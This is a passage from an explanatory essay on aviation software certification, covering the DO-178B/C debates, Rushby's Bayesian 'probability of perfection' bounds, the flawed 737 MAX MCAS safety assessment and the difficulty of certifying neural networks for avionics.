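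These additional purposes weaken the case against MC/DC. A team that wrote very detailed requirements in order to pass may have prevented errors that the tests would otherwise have found. Dropping the objective could therefore do harm even if most of the survey's respondents are right that the tests rarely reveal errors. An analysis tool that tested code as thoroughly without needing such detailed requirements might look like an adequate substitute but remove part of the protection.

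Rushby also worried about changes outside the standard. Manufacturers were outsourcing software to companies without a tradition of safety culture and monitoring their subcontractors less closely than before. If the good record had depended on experience and close supervision, it could get worse even if every developer still met all of the standard's objectives.

### An unplanned experiment

Daniels, who worked for the avionics software company Verocel, was similarly concerned that the industry might stop doing something that mattered if it didn't know why DO-178B worked. People who wanted to cut costs were arguing that some of the standard's objectives were unnecessary. In 2014, more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of one carrying passengers to a software failure. Daniels called this result both comforting and surprising.

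Daniels suspected that pilots deserved some of the credit for the software's safety record. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur indicated to its pilot both that it was flying too fast and that it was close to stalling. According to the National Research Council, an accelerometer, a motion sensor, had failed. The unit that used it had stored a record of the failure but, because of a software flaw, did not recheck the sensor after the power was turned off and on again. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet, and he landed safely back at Perth. A safety record that counts only lost aircraft leaves out such flights. If crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails, as Daniels feared, similar software could have a worse record in future.

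Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find the argument from the service record unconvincing. Careful developers might comply with the standard and also produce safe software, without the compliance causing the safety. Nobody has accurately measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and doing so would be hard because serious failures are rare, versions of a standard overlap, and there are anecdotes of lenient assessors. A standard that suited older aircraft might also work less well for systems with more complex processors or more autonomy.

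Holloway had taken a more favourable view of the same record in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, where he called the empirical evidence that DO-178B has been successful "quite strong". But he added that it is hard to predict whether the success will continue without knowing the reasons for it, so the two papers have the same practical implication.

Graydon and Holloway argue that relying on an unproven standard is an experiment, because developers build the software first and find out later whether it is safe. If nobody decides in advance what data to collect, the experiment is unplanned and unlikely to give a clear answer. In 2014 they organised a workshop on how to do better, but participants did not agree on what it would mean for a standard to work.

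Regulators probably care most about whether compliance limits uncertainty about a system's safety, which Graydon and Holloway consider impossible to settle with current knowledge. A standard might also work by preventing known mistakes, by teaching developers or keeping out incompetent ones, or by giving certifiers leverage. A certifier who can refuse approval can press a company to adopt a safer design, even if the standard's objectives are imperfect. In that case, much of the safety comes from the certifier's expertise, which a study of the objectives alone would miss.

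In one of several studies suggested at the workshop, McDermid proposed checking whether standards work better at higher levels. Researchers could search records of bugs, incidents and accidents to see whether dangerous faults are less common in software from those levels. This would extend German's comparison to software in service. However, companies may not release the records, and one company may log every defect while another logs only those that remain after the first tests.

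Researchers could also survey assessors to find out whether they interpret an objective the same way. A survey cannot establish whether the opinions it collects are correct, including the low opinion of MC/DC. Experiments with people can establish cause and effect more reliably. For example, researchers could plant faults in a program and count how many the reviewers find. Students are easy to recruit but may not perform like professionals, who have little time to volunteer.

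Daniels suggested verifying existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to DO-178B. One team would work to level D. Another would work to level C and then add the activities for levels B and A in turn, recording the defects found and the effort spent at each stage. This would give the first public figures for what each level adds. The experiment would not measure any benefit from writing software with the standard in mind from the start, which may be a large part of the standard's effect.

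Graydon and Holloway recommended a mixture of such studies because each has different weaknesses. They also suggested that a trusted intermediary could collect company data and remove identifying details, and that companies could let employees take part in experiments. The committees could help by defining what it would mean for their standards to work.

### Reconstructing the argument in DO-178C

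In Explicate '78, a project that began in September 2012, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed DO-178C's implicit argument by reading the standard closely. This approach needed neither company data nor volunteers.

They divided the argument into conclusions, the premises that support them, and warrants, which are the reasons the premises are enough to establish the conclusions. They used the standard's own words wherever possible and added no reasons of their own. FAA specialists, including the agency's former chief scientist for software, reviewed the results.

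Here is the argument for level D, with one of its two branches in full:

- **Conclusion:** level D software does what it is meant to do and is safe enough for that level.
  - **Premise:** the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system's requirements.
    - They comply with the system's requirements.
    - They are accurate and consistent.
    - They can be traced to the system's requirements.
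    - **Evidence for all three:** the recorded results of reviews, analyses and tests.
  - **Premise:** the finished program is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

The top step is fairly strong. If the system's requirements include everything needed for safety, and the program meets them, the program is safe. The lower step is weaker because its warrant asserts that the three findings are enough without explaining why. DO-178C also does not define "accurate" for requirements, so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that developers and certifiers share a definition from elsewhere.

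At level C, the high-level requirements must also be verifiable, follow the project's standards and contain accurate algorithms. If the three original properties are enough at level D, it is not obvious why level C needs three more, or why it needs these three. Holloway and Graydon found that they could not answer such questions in general, because the answers depend on the details of a project. They thought this might justify the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of a specific product.

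The reconstruction also showed that no objective in DO-178C directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are complete. Under the standard, all documents used as evidence should be complete, which includes defining a response for the whole range of valid inputs. But if the windshear requirements gave no response to one valid radar reading, they could still be accurate, consistent and traceable. A reviewer might notice the gap while checking compliance, or an assessor might insist on a separate check. Holloway and Graydon think differences of this kind may explain why some approvals reportedly take more effort than others.

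DO-248C, the companion document to DO-178C, was the obvious place to look for the missing reasons. It contains 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale. Holloway hoped the rationale would provide a basis for the reconstruction, and it explains some points, including why independent checking may help. However, Graydon and Holloway say it briefly discusses some specific objectives but doesn't give an overall argument.

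The committee had tried to write a comprehensive rationale but could not agree on one. According to Holloway and Graydon, its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why, and they agreed even less on why an objective belonged at one level rather than another. The objectives can still be right. One engineer may want MC/DC because it improves testing and another because it exposes unreachable code, and both may be right. Such agreement rests mostly on engineering judgement. It can support a list of checks that has worked before, but it offers little help in deciding what could safely replace one of them.

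Holloway (2015), in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. He thought certification concentrated on producing documents and left the reasons they were enough mostly unstated, which made it hard to know which evidence mattered most or what developers could change without affecting the outcome. He concluded that evidence is always necessary but never sufficient. The four windshear tests are a small example, since the program passed them even with its brackets misplaced, and someone still had to explain why those tests were the right ones.

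His warning also applies to the critics' demands, because more figures like German's would not show whether the rules work without an argument connecting anomalies to accidents. An explicit argument does not guarantee safety either. Rushby notes that an independent review of the 2006 crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, found its written safety case worthless.

Early in the project, Holloway sorted the objectives by their likely role in the argument. Some concern the correctness of the software. Others give grounds for confidence in that correctness. Statement coverage belongs to this second group because a program can be correct even if the tests never ran some of its code. The rest provide context, for example by defining the activities to be done.

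| Level | Correctness | Confidence | Context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 36 | 14 | 71 |
| B | 20 | 35 | 14 | 69 |
| C | 18 | 31 | 14 | 63 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 8 | 26 |

Holloway counts one more objective at level C than Rapita Systems does. Half of the objectives at level A provide confidence, and in the final version of their argument Holloway and Graydon treat every difference between levels A and B as a matter of confidence. On this reading, level A work gives people more reason than level B work to believe that a program is correct, but does not necessarily make the program more correct.

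### Turning confidence into a failure probability

If the levels differ in confidence, engineers may be able to express that confidence as a number and calculate with it. Rushby traces the idea to work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. They proposed asking how likely software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfection in this sense allows harmless faults, but it is stricter than correctness because a program that correctly follows a dangerous requirement is not perfect.

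Perfect software never fails, so the chance of failure on any one occasion comes entirely from the possibility that the software is imperfect:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Testing can put an upper limit on the probability that imperfect software will fail, and good development can lower the probability that the software is imperfect. In Rushby's example, regulators of nuclear protection systems assumed the software was imperfect and typically asked for enough testing to show that it failed less than once in 1,000 demands, or occasions when it had to act. If they had accepted a 90 per cent chance of perfection, tests showing fewer than one failure in 100 demands would have supported the same overall figure at much lower cost.

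To combine confidence with a test result, let θ be the assessor's probability, before the test, that the software is perfect, and let q be the software's probability of failing dangerously on one demand. Then q is zero with probability θ and positive with probability 1 − θ, and the assessor does not have to say how likely each positive value is.

The software then handles n demands without failing. Imperfect software passes such a test with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is

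(1 − θ) × A ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × B]

where A is the average of q(1 − q)ⁿ over the possible imperfect programs, and B is the average of (1 − q)ⁿ.

A has a maximum. If q is large, the software would probably have failed the test. If q is tiny, the software would pass but rarely fail afterwards. The worst value lies between these, at q = 1 ÷ (n + 1), where q(1 − q)ⁿ is just under 1 ÷ (e × n), with e ≈ 2.718. The denominator cannot be smaller than θ, because B cannot be negative. Therefore:

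expected failure probability ≤ (1 − θ) ÷ (θ × e × n)

If θ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 2.718 × 10,000), or about 4 in a million. An assessor who started in complete ignorance, like the one in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, would expect about 100 in a million after the same test. Researchers call the method behind this bound conservative Bayesian inference because it assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with θ.

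The result depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence in perfection, θ | Bound after 10,000 demands without failure |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 in a million |
| 0.9 | 4 in a million |
| 0.99 | 4 in 10 million |
| 0.999 | 4 in 100 million |

At high confidence, cutting the assessor's doubt to a tenth has about the same effect as testing for ten times as long. A failure probability of one in a billion is hard to reach either way. With θ = 0.9, the software would have to handle about 41 million demands without failure. With only 10,000 failure-free demands, the doubt would have to be below about 1 in 37,000.

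Aviation's traditional approach treats imperfect software as certain to fail, so the probability that the software is imperfect would have to be below one in a billion. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, calls that "completely implausible". He found no credible combination of values for the probability of imperfection and the probability that imperfect software fails that would give a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. He therefore returned to the original meaning of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure to happen in the entire life of an aircraft type. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the software is perfect, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that it will never fail dangerously, however many flights it makes.

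Experience without failures can raise that figure. Rushby reports that Strigini and Povyakalo found the worst case for this calculation too. If θ is 0.9 and the software has completed a tenth of its total demands without failing, the chance that it will complete the rest without failing is at least about 93 per cent.

A new aircraft is far from that point. It might have made 1,000 test flights, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time Rushby wrote. He argues that certifiers at first need confidence only in perhaps six months of flying by a small fleet. If nothing goes wrong, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. If a fault appears, investigators can find it and the FAA can order a correction.

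Rushby thinks this is the first plausible statistical model of why aircraft certification has succeeded. Under this model, approval rests on reasonable initial confidence, followed by careful attention to what happens in service, rather than on knowing that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹.

Probability of perfection is also useful in design. Two separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot just multiply their failure rates. But Rushby reports that they can multiply the failure rate of a complex system by the probability that a separate safety monitor is imperfect. If the system fails once in 100,000 demands and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100 million. This works best when the monitor is simple enough that a high probability of perfection is believable.

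### Where the confidence comes from

The calculations are sound if the value of θ is correct, but no test measures θ. Rushby suggests interpreting it as the proportion of fault-free systems among all those that a given development process might produce for the same requirements. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, eight perfect products in a row would be enough to justify a θ of 0.9. However, somebody would have to know that all eight were perfect, and years without an accident do not establish that.

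Defect counts are a reason for lower confidence. Ladkin (2005) reports that he, McDermid and two other specialists agreed that good practice produced less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code. A program of 100,000 lines could meet that standard with almost 100 defects. Perfection requires only that all of them be harmless, and most might be, but German's study found serious defects in certified software. An assessor who chooses θ = 0.9 has to believe there is a 90% chance that none of the remaining defects is dangerous.

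Rushby's own figures show how much room there is for disagreement. In his 2011 paper, he worked backwards from incidents in service. He guessed that recent software failed about once in 10 million hours, and that extensive testing of whole aircraft had limited the failure rate of imperfect software to 1 in 1,000. Dividing the first rate by the second gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that level A software was imperfect. By 2017, he was basing his argument on a 1 in 10 chance. The two figures serve different purposes, but they differ by a factor of 1,000, and there is no measurement to show which is more accurate.

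*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues more broadly that statistical methods for evaluating software rest on unwarranted assumptions and produce overly optimistic failure rates. The bound above does assume that the test demands are independent and resemble those in service. If a flight control program has handled 10,000 calm approaches, that is little evidence that it can handle a storm. Choosing the least favourable beliefs about q does not correct for an unrepresentative test.

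Rushby wants θ to come from a structured argument in which reviewers search for anything that could undermine each step. In most cases, he recommends that experts decide whether the evidence passes a threshold, perhaps after using models to see how much each item matters, rather than calculate a probability for every item. θ is therefore still an engineering judgement, but a much more modest one than 10⁻⁹, and experience can show it to be wrong. If assessors are right to give each of ten aircraft types a 90 per cent chance of having no dangerous fault, they should expect one of the ten to have one.

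## 2018–2020: The 737 MAX and the reliability of expert assessment

The Boeing 737 MAX 8 had a dangerous design fault when the FAA approved it in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing all 157 on board. On both flights, a false sensor reading set off an automatic function that pushed the nose down repeatedly. Official investigators then examined the safety assessment of that function in unusual detail, so the case shows where the experts' judgement went wrong.

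### What MCAS did

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack. This is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if the angle becomes too large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter the nose-up tendency. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.

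The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore cause repeated nose-down movements until the pilots disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches.

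### How Boeing classed the hazard

In late 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to assess the risk of an unwanted MCAS activation. The function could then move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and Boeing classed the hazard as "major" in normal flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian accident investigators' final report on flight 610, this classification did not require the detailed failure analyses that a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one would have, and it allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

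In the simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the extra force on the control column. But nobody simulated a false sensor reading, which would also have set off the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that it was testing the response to the movement, whatever had caused it (*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, NTSB, 2019). That would have been reasonable if a false reading did not also change what the pilots saw and heard.

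In March 2016, after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more authority at low speed, Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation. The stabiliser could move a total of only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations could take it to the end of its range. Boeing kept the "major" hazard classification because it considered high speed the critical case, and the high-speed limit had hardly changed.

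KNKT contradicts itself on whether Boeing tested the larger movement. One passage says that pilots tried it in the simulator at low speed and rated it "minor", but the findings say that no simulator test ever reached 2.5 degrees. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review for the FAA by specialists from the agency, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that the written safety assessment covered only revision C of the requirements. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

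Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations. They decided that several activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would correct each movement before the next.

KNKT's figures show how much depended on whether a failure was classed as major or hazardous. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 250 MAX aircraft had flown roughly 500,000 hours in total. Each aircraft had two sensors, so one sensor failure in that time is a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour. This rate satisfies the limit of 10⁻⁵ for a major failure but is ten times the limit for a hazardous one.

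A single failure is weak evidence for a failure rate, and the longer record of the 737 suggests a lower one. Boeing counted 25 stick shaker activations, mostly caused by faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. At that rate, a single sensor might just have been reliable enough if its failure was classed as hazardous. But the rules forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however reliable the sensor.

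Boeing did class the malfunction as hazardous in a wider range of conditions, outside normal flight. JATR found that the safety assessment put the probability of being in those conditions at 1 in 1,000 and multiplied it by the probability of the system failing. The system could then meet the required 10⁻⁷ with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. In JATR's view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and using it this way was not standard practice.

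Another analysis, of angle-of-attack sensor failures, might have caught the problem. Boeing had examined what would happen if one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It treated this combination as the worst case, potentially catastrophic but improbable enough to accept, and did not examine lesser failures separately. JATR found that Boeing did not update the analysis after adding MCAS, which made a single false reading far more dangerous.

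### The pilots Boeing assumed

The "major" classification was right only if pilots responded as expected. Boeing made four assumptions about their response. It used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The table compares the assumptions with what happened on the two accident flights and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when another crew had the same problem and landed safely.

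| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | The crew on the previous Lion Air flight took 3 minutes 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to find the solution |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The force on flight 610's control column reached 103 pounds; the short-term limit in the rules is 75 |
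| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force | Flight 610's captain pulled back within two seconds, but used electric trim only after 10 seconds the first time and 8 the second |
| Pilots follow the procedures they have memorised | The previous crew used the cutout switches and flight 610's crew did not; the Ethiopian crew apparently used them, then reconnected the trim |

Boeing's expectations about timing came from FAA flight-test guidance. Under it, test pilots wait before correcting a malfunction, often one second for recognition and three for reaction. JATR found that manufacturers seemed to read this as the time an airline pilot would need. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. If the pilot did not intervene, it would move 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.

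JATR could find no study that supported these times. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and test pilots know which malfunction is coming. There was evidence against the assumption before the FAA approved the aircraft. A NASA study published in 2013 found that working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event, and FAA studies found that general aviation pilots could take many seconds and sometimes minutes. The NTSB points out that a joint study by the FAA and industry called for better ways to establish how people respond to failures in 2002.

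Boeing had, however, followed accepted practice. KNKT describes the assumptions as industry standards that the FAA also used. It lists other factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, incomplete maintenance records and poor coordination between the pilots.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions in the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian final report named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service. The NTSB (2023) objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. But whoever was to blame, if trained crews can fail to respond as assumed, a safety assessment has to allow for that.

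### Who checked the assessment

The FAA has too few staff to check every part of a new aircraft, and US law lets it delegate some of the work. Since 2009, an organisation within Boeing has made findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. At the time of JATR's review, this organisation had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA office covered five families of Boeing airliner.

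JATR notes that most aviation authorities delegate work, which gives them access to more expertise, and that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the authority stays involved. The FAA did not stay involved in this way with MCAS. It initially retained the review of the related safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, and Boeing told the agency's flight test staff about its greater authority at low speed. But the information was spread over many documents and went to separate groups. The summary of the hazard assessment reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand the function.

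JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They had to try to settle questions inside the company before taking them to the agency's experts. JATR believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

A closer review might not have questioned the response times, because they came from the FAA's own guidance. Having several reviewers gives less protection if they share an assumption, because they can miss the same errors, much as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made the same mistakes despite working independently.

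### Software that met its requirements

The MCAS software largely did what Boeing had specified. It received a high angle-of-attack reading and lowered the nose, then waited five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming and did it again. The FAA's review of the aircraft lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues, and both came from the system's design rather than coding errors.

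More rigorous work under DO-178C would have done little to prevent the accidents. Level A testing would have confirmed more thoroughly that MCAS met its requirements, but not that those requirements were safe. A more severe hazard classification could still have helped. KNKT thinks it would have led Boeing to analyse the failure in more depth and avoid relying on one sensor.

Boeing's description of the 737 MAX included an alert to tell pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed before the aircraft entered service. KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, counts the missing alert as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash because it could have helped the pilots and mechanics identify the faulty sensor.

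### New rules for assumptions about pilots

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reconsider its assumptions about pilots, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and it wanted other manufacturers to do the same for all airliners certified in the United States. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and to require their use.

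Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act bars the FAA from delegating compliance findings or safety assessment reviews for critical design features of airliners until the agency has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human factors. Manufacturers must also give the FAA details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail.

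The FAA's guidance took longer to change. Boeing had used the 1988 circular on system safety, although an advisory group had recommended a replacement in 2001. JATR called the old guidance "geriatric". The FAA did not replace the 1988 circular until 2024, with the circular that advises developers to check assumed crew responses with specialists. These changes make an unsupported assumption easier to find, but people still have to decide which assumptions matter and how realistic a test must be.

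### How far to trust expert estimates

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for measuring how accurately experts estimate quantities. Experts answer the questions of interest along with others to which the organisers already know the answers. For each quantity, they give a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the true value. If a well-calibrated expert answers ten questions, their ranges should miss the true value about once, and would miss it four or more times only about 1 per cent of the time. The organisers then give more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

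*Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 panels that had used the method since 2006. It weighted experts by their performance on some of the questions with known answers, then tested those weights on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and precision, performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels. The performance-weighted estimates were more precise but less well calibrated. The results support testing experts rather than relying on their seniority, but they concern numerical estimates and do not show how well an engineer can tell that a list of hazards is incomplete, which was a large part of the problem with MCAS.

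Defenders of certification can reply that one failure is weak evidence against a practice with such a strong record. JATR itself credits the FAA's process with a major role in that record. Over five years, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. A method that relies on people will sometimes fail, but many other assessments must have been good enough to achieve this record.

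The accidents are much stronger evidence against this particular assessment. If a failure occurs once in a billion hours, the chance of seeing it in a fleet's first 500,000 hours is about 1 in 2,000. An aircraft may have a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so the chance of seeing at least one of them is about 1 in 20, and a single crash might have been bad luck. A second crash with the same cause less than five months later is very hard to explain that way.

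Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and the FAA's guidance allowed other manufacturers to use them too. The NTSB was concerned that other airliners might have the same weakness. Their good safety record is some reassurance, but it may only mean that few of their failures have required such a quick response from the crew.

Boeing and the FAA could have used a simulator, rather than judgement, to find out how airline crews respond to a false sensor reading and all the alerts it triggers. Testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, but it can reveal a common problem with crew response. If one crew in five could not cope, a trial with 20 crews would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that failed.

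## 2018–2023: Why machine learning weakens the grounds for judgement

The engineers who assessed MCAS misjudged how pilots would respond to it, but they could read what the function was designed to do. After the crashes, investigators could identify faults in that design. A trained neural network has no comparable design to read, because its behaviour comes from weights that a training algorithm has set.

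Reviewers had more grounds for judging hand-written code than for judging a neural network. They could read the code and trace it to requirements. They knew what mistakes programmers tend to make, and they could compare a new product with decades of similar ones. By 2020, manufacturers and regulators were working out how many of these grounds would still apply to networks.

### What the gap analyses found

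The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative, brought together specialists from companies such as Airbus, Boeing and Honeywell with staff from the FAA and NASA. They concluded in AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) that DO-178C and related standards depend on explicitly specified behaviour, which engineers can trace to the source code. Machine learning does not supply that specification. The group found a large literature on AI but little research on assuring its safety, and expected commercial aviation to start with models that stop learning before they enter service.

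SAE, a US standards body, and EUROCAE had meanwhile formed a joint committee to write a standard for machine learning. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually known by its subtitle, *Statement of Concerns*. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) lists its main points. Data define the model's behaviour, which disrupts the usual ways of writing and tracing requirements. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, and conventional checks are less likely to find it. Even the designers may be unable to explain an output. Engineers also describe the component's performance with probabilities, but have to connect it to systems that they specify exactly.

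The third analysis came from a French working group with members from the aviation, rail and car industries. Delseny and colleagues named seven challenges, including "specifiability", the problem of stating what the model should do. They wanted new practices to come from within the machine learning field, with software and systems engineers taking part.

Many of the people who worked on these documents were employed by companies that want to install neural networks, so they had little reason to exaggerate the obstacles. They examined the standards, though, and a gap in a standard does not show how often a network will fail. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, anticipates no change to the European regulations if models learn only before installation. Those regulations require equipment to perform its function safely in all foreseeable conditions,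 whatever the technology, but there is a gap in the accepted methods of showing that it does.

### Full coverage from a single test

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong with structural coverage. Suppose it forms part of the windshear program. It receives the headwind at the aircraft, a, and the headwind further along the flight path, b, both in tens of knots. The requirement is to alert the crew if the two differ by more than 15 knots. The network has two units, one for a gain in headwind and one for a loss:

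G = max(0, b − a)

L = max(0, a − b)

score = (1 × G) + (1 × L) − 1.5

Ordinary code outside the network sounds the alert if the score is above zero. If training had produced a weight of 0 for L instead of 1, a loss of headwind would not affect the score. This is the more dangerous kind of shear because the aircraft loses airspeed and lift.

| Headwind now | Headwind ahead | G | L | Score with correct weights | Score with L's weight at 0 |
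|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 knots | 30 knots | 2 | 0 | 0.5 (alert) | 0.5 (alert) |
| 30 knots | 10 knots | 0 | 2 | 0.5 (alert) | −1.5 (no alert) |
| 20 knots | 20 knots | 0 | 0 | −1.5 (no alert) | −1.5 (no alert) |

The program that runs this network is a short loop. For each unit, it multiplies the inputs by their weights, adds the results, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. In the first row's test, the total is 2 for one unit and −2 for the other, so the test covers both outcomes of the program's only real decision, whether the total is negative. It also executes every statement and achieves MC/DC, the most demanding coverage in DO-178C. The code is identical for both sets of weights, so the coverage is too. The faulty network passes with 100 per cent coverage but would stay silent in the second row.

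Full coverage also failed to expose the misplaced brackets in the earlier windshear example, but a reviewer could have seen them in the code. Here the code is correct, and one of the weights is wrong.

A finer measure could require tests that make each unit produce both zero and a positive value. Testers would then have to include the second row, which would reveal the fault. Testing every combination of zero and positive outputs soon becomes impractical in larger networks, since 50 such units have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Dmitriev and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers were studying coverage measures designed for networks, but that these new methods were often at an early stage.

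There is a further loss. MC/DC normally pushes engineers to write detailed requirements, as Rushby had noted, but not if one test exercises everything.

### Weights without requirements

The weights in this small network still mean something, because one unit handles gains and the other losses. Training has no reason to arrive at such a tidy arrangement. As long as neither headwind is negative, the following network gives exactly the same scores:

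score = 2 × max(0, b − a) + max(0, a) − max(0, b) − 1.5

For a drop from 30 knots to 10, it calculates 0 + 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and correctly raises the alert. Yet none of its three units detects a loss of headwind. The right answer comes from two units that each respond to a single wind speed, and both also affect the score when the headwind increases. An engineer who adjusted one of their weights to improve the response to losses would also change the response to gains.

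The size of a weight is no better guide. The engineer could multiply all of a unit's input weights by ten and divide its output weight by ten without changing the network's behaviour, so a weight of 0.1 has no meaning on its own. The engineer could truthfully record that the whole network implements the whole requirement, but a reviewer would learn nothing from it.

In hand-written code, a reviewer who finds a line with no requirement behind it can tell that something is wrong. A reviewer can't find unwanted behaviour in a network this way, because the same weights produce both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. In slides, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2023) called the traceability objectives irrelevant, since neither a weight nor a line of the code represents a design choice that anyone could trace to a specific requirement. That leaves open whether the developer has introduced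 any unintended behaviour, a question the objectives used to help answer.

### Mistakes that nobody made by hand

Experienced reviewers know where programmers make mistakes, and can look for errors like those in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A network's errors have other origins, of which Delseny and colleagues distinguish three. The windshear network can illustrate each.

An approximation error arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent the right answer. Suppose the engineers had used a weighted sum of a and b, with no units that cut off at zero. The score for two headwinds of 20 knots would then be the average of the scores for a change from 10 to 30 and a change from 30 to 10. A model that raised the alert for both changes would also raise it for the steady wind, however it was trained.

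An estimation error, also called a generalisation error, comes from having only a sample of the possible inputs. If every shear in the training data was a gain in headwind, the network with L's weight at 0 would fit all the examples perfectly, so its training results would not distinguish it from the correct network.

An optimisation error means the training algorithm stopped before it found the best weights the data allowed. For instance, a unit that outputs zero for every training example gives the usual algorithms no information about how to adjust its weights, so they may stay unchanged.

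These errors can all occur without anyone being careless in the usual sense. Someone may have chosen the data badly, but the mistake could be that nobody thought to record a particular flight.

The skill of the team is also harder to infer from the product. An FAA presentation (2023) lists as an advantage of machine learning that designers can use it "without requiring specific engineering knowledge", and as a disadvantage that it is difficult to verify. A team that writes working windshear code by hand has probably had to learn something about windshear, whereas a team that trains a network may get good test results without learning anything about it.

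In 2020, certified airliners contained no similar products for comparison. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records gives a method with no earlier products a chance of one half, which just expresses ignorance. Even a growing record would need careful interpretation, because two networks can share the same code and structure but behave quite differently if their developers trained them on different data.

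### A reference table for collision avoidance

These weaknesses matter less when engineers already have the right answers in another form. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which Dmitriev and colleagues mention among the possible uses of neural networks on aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance which advice to give in a very large number of encounters with another aircraft, and stored the results in a table. The table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers trained networks to reproduce its advice in far less space.

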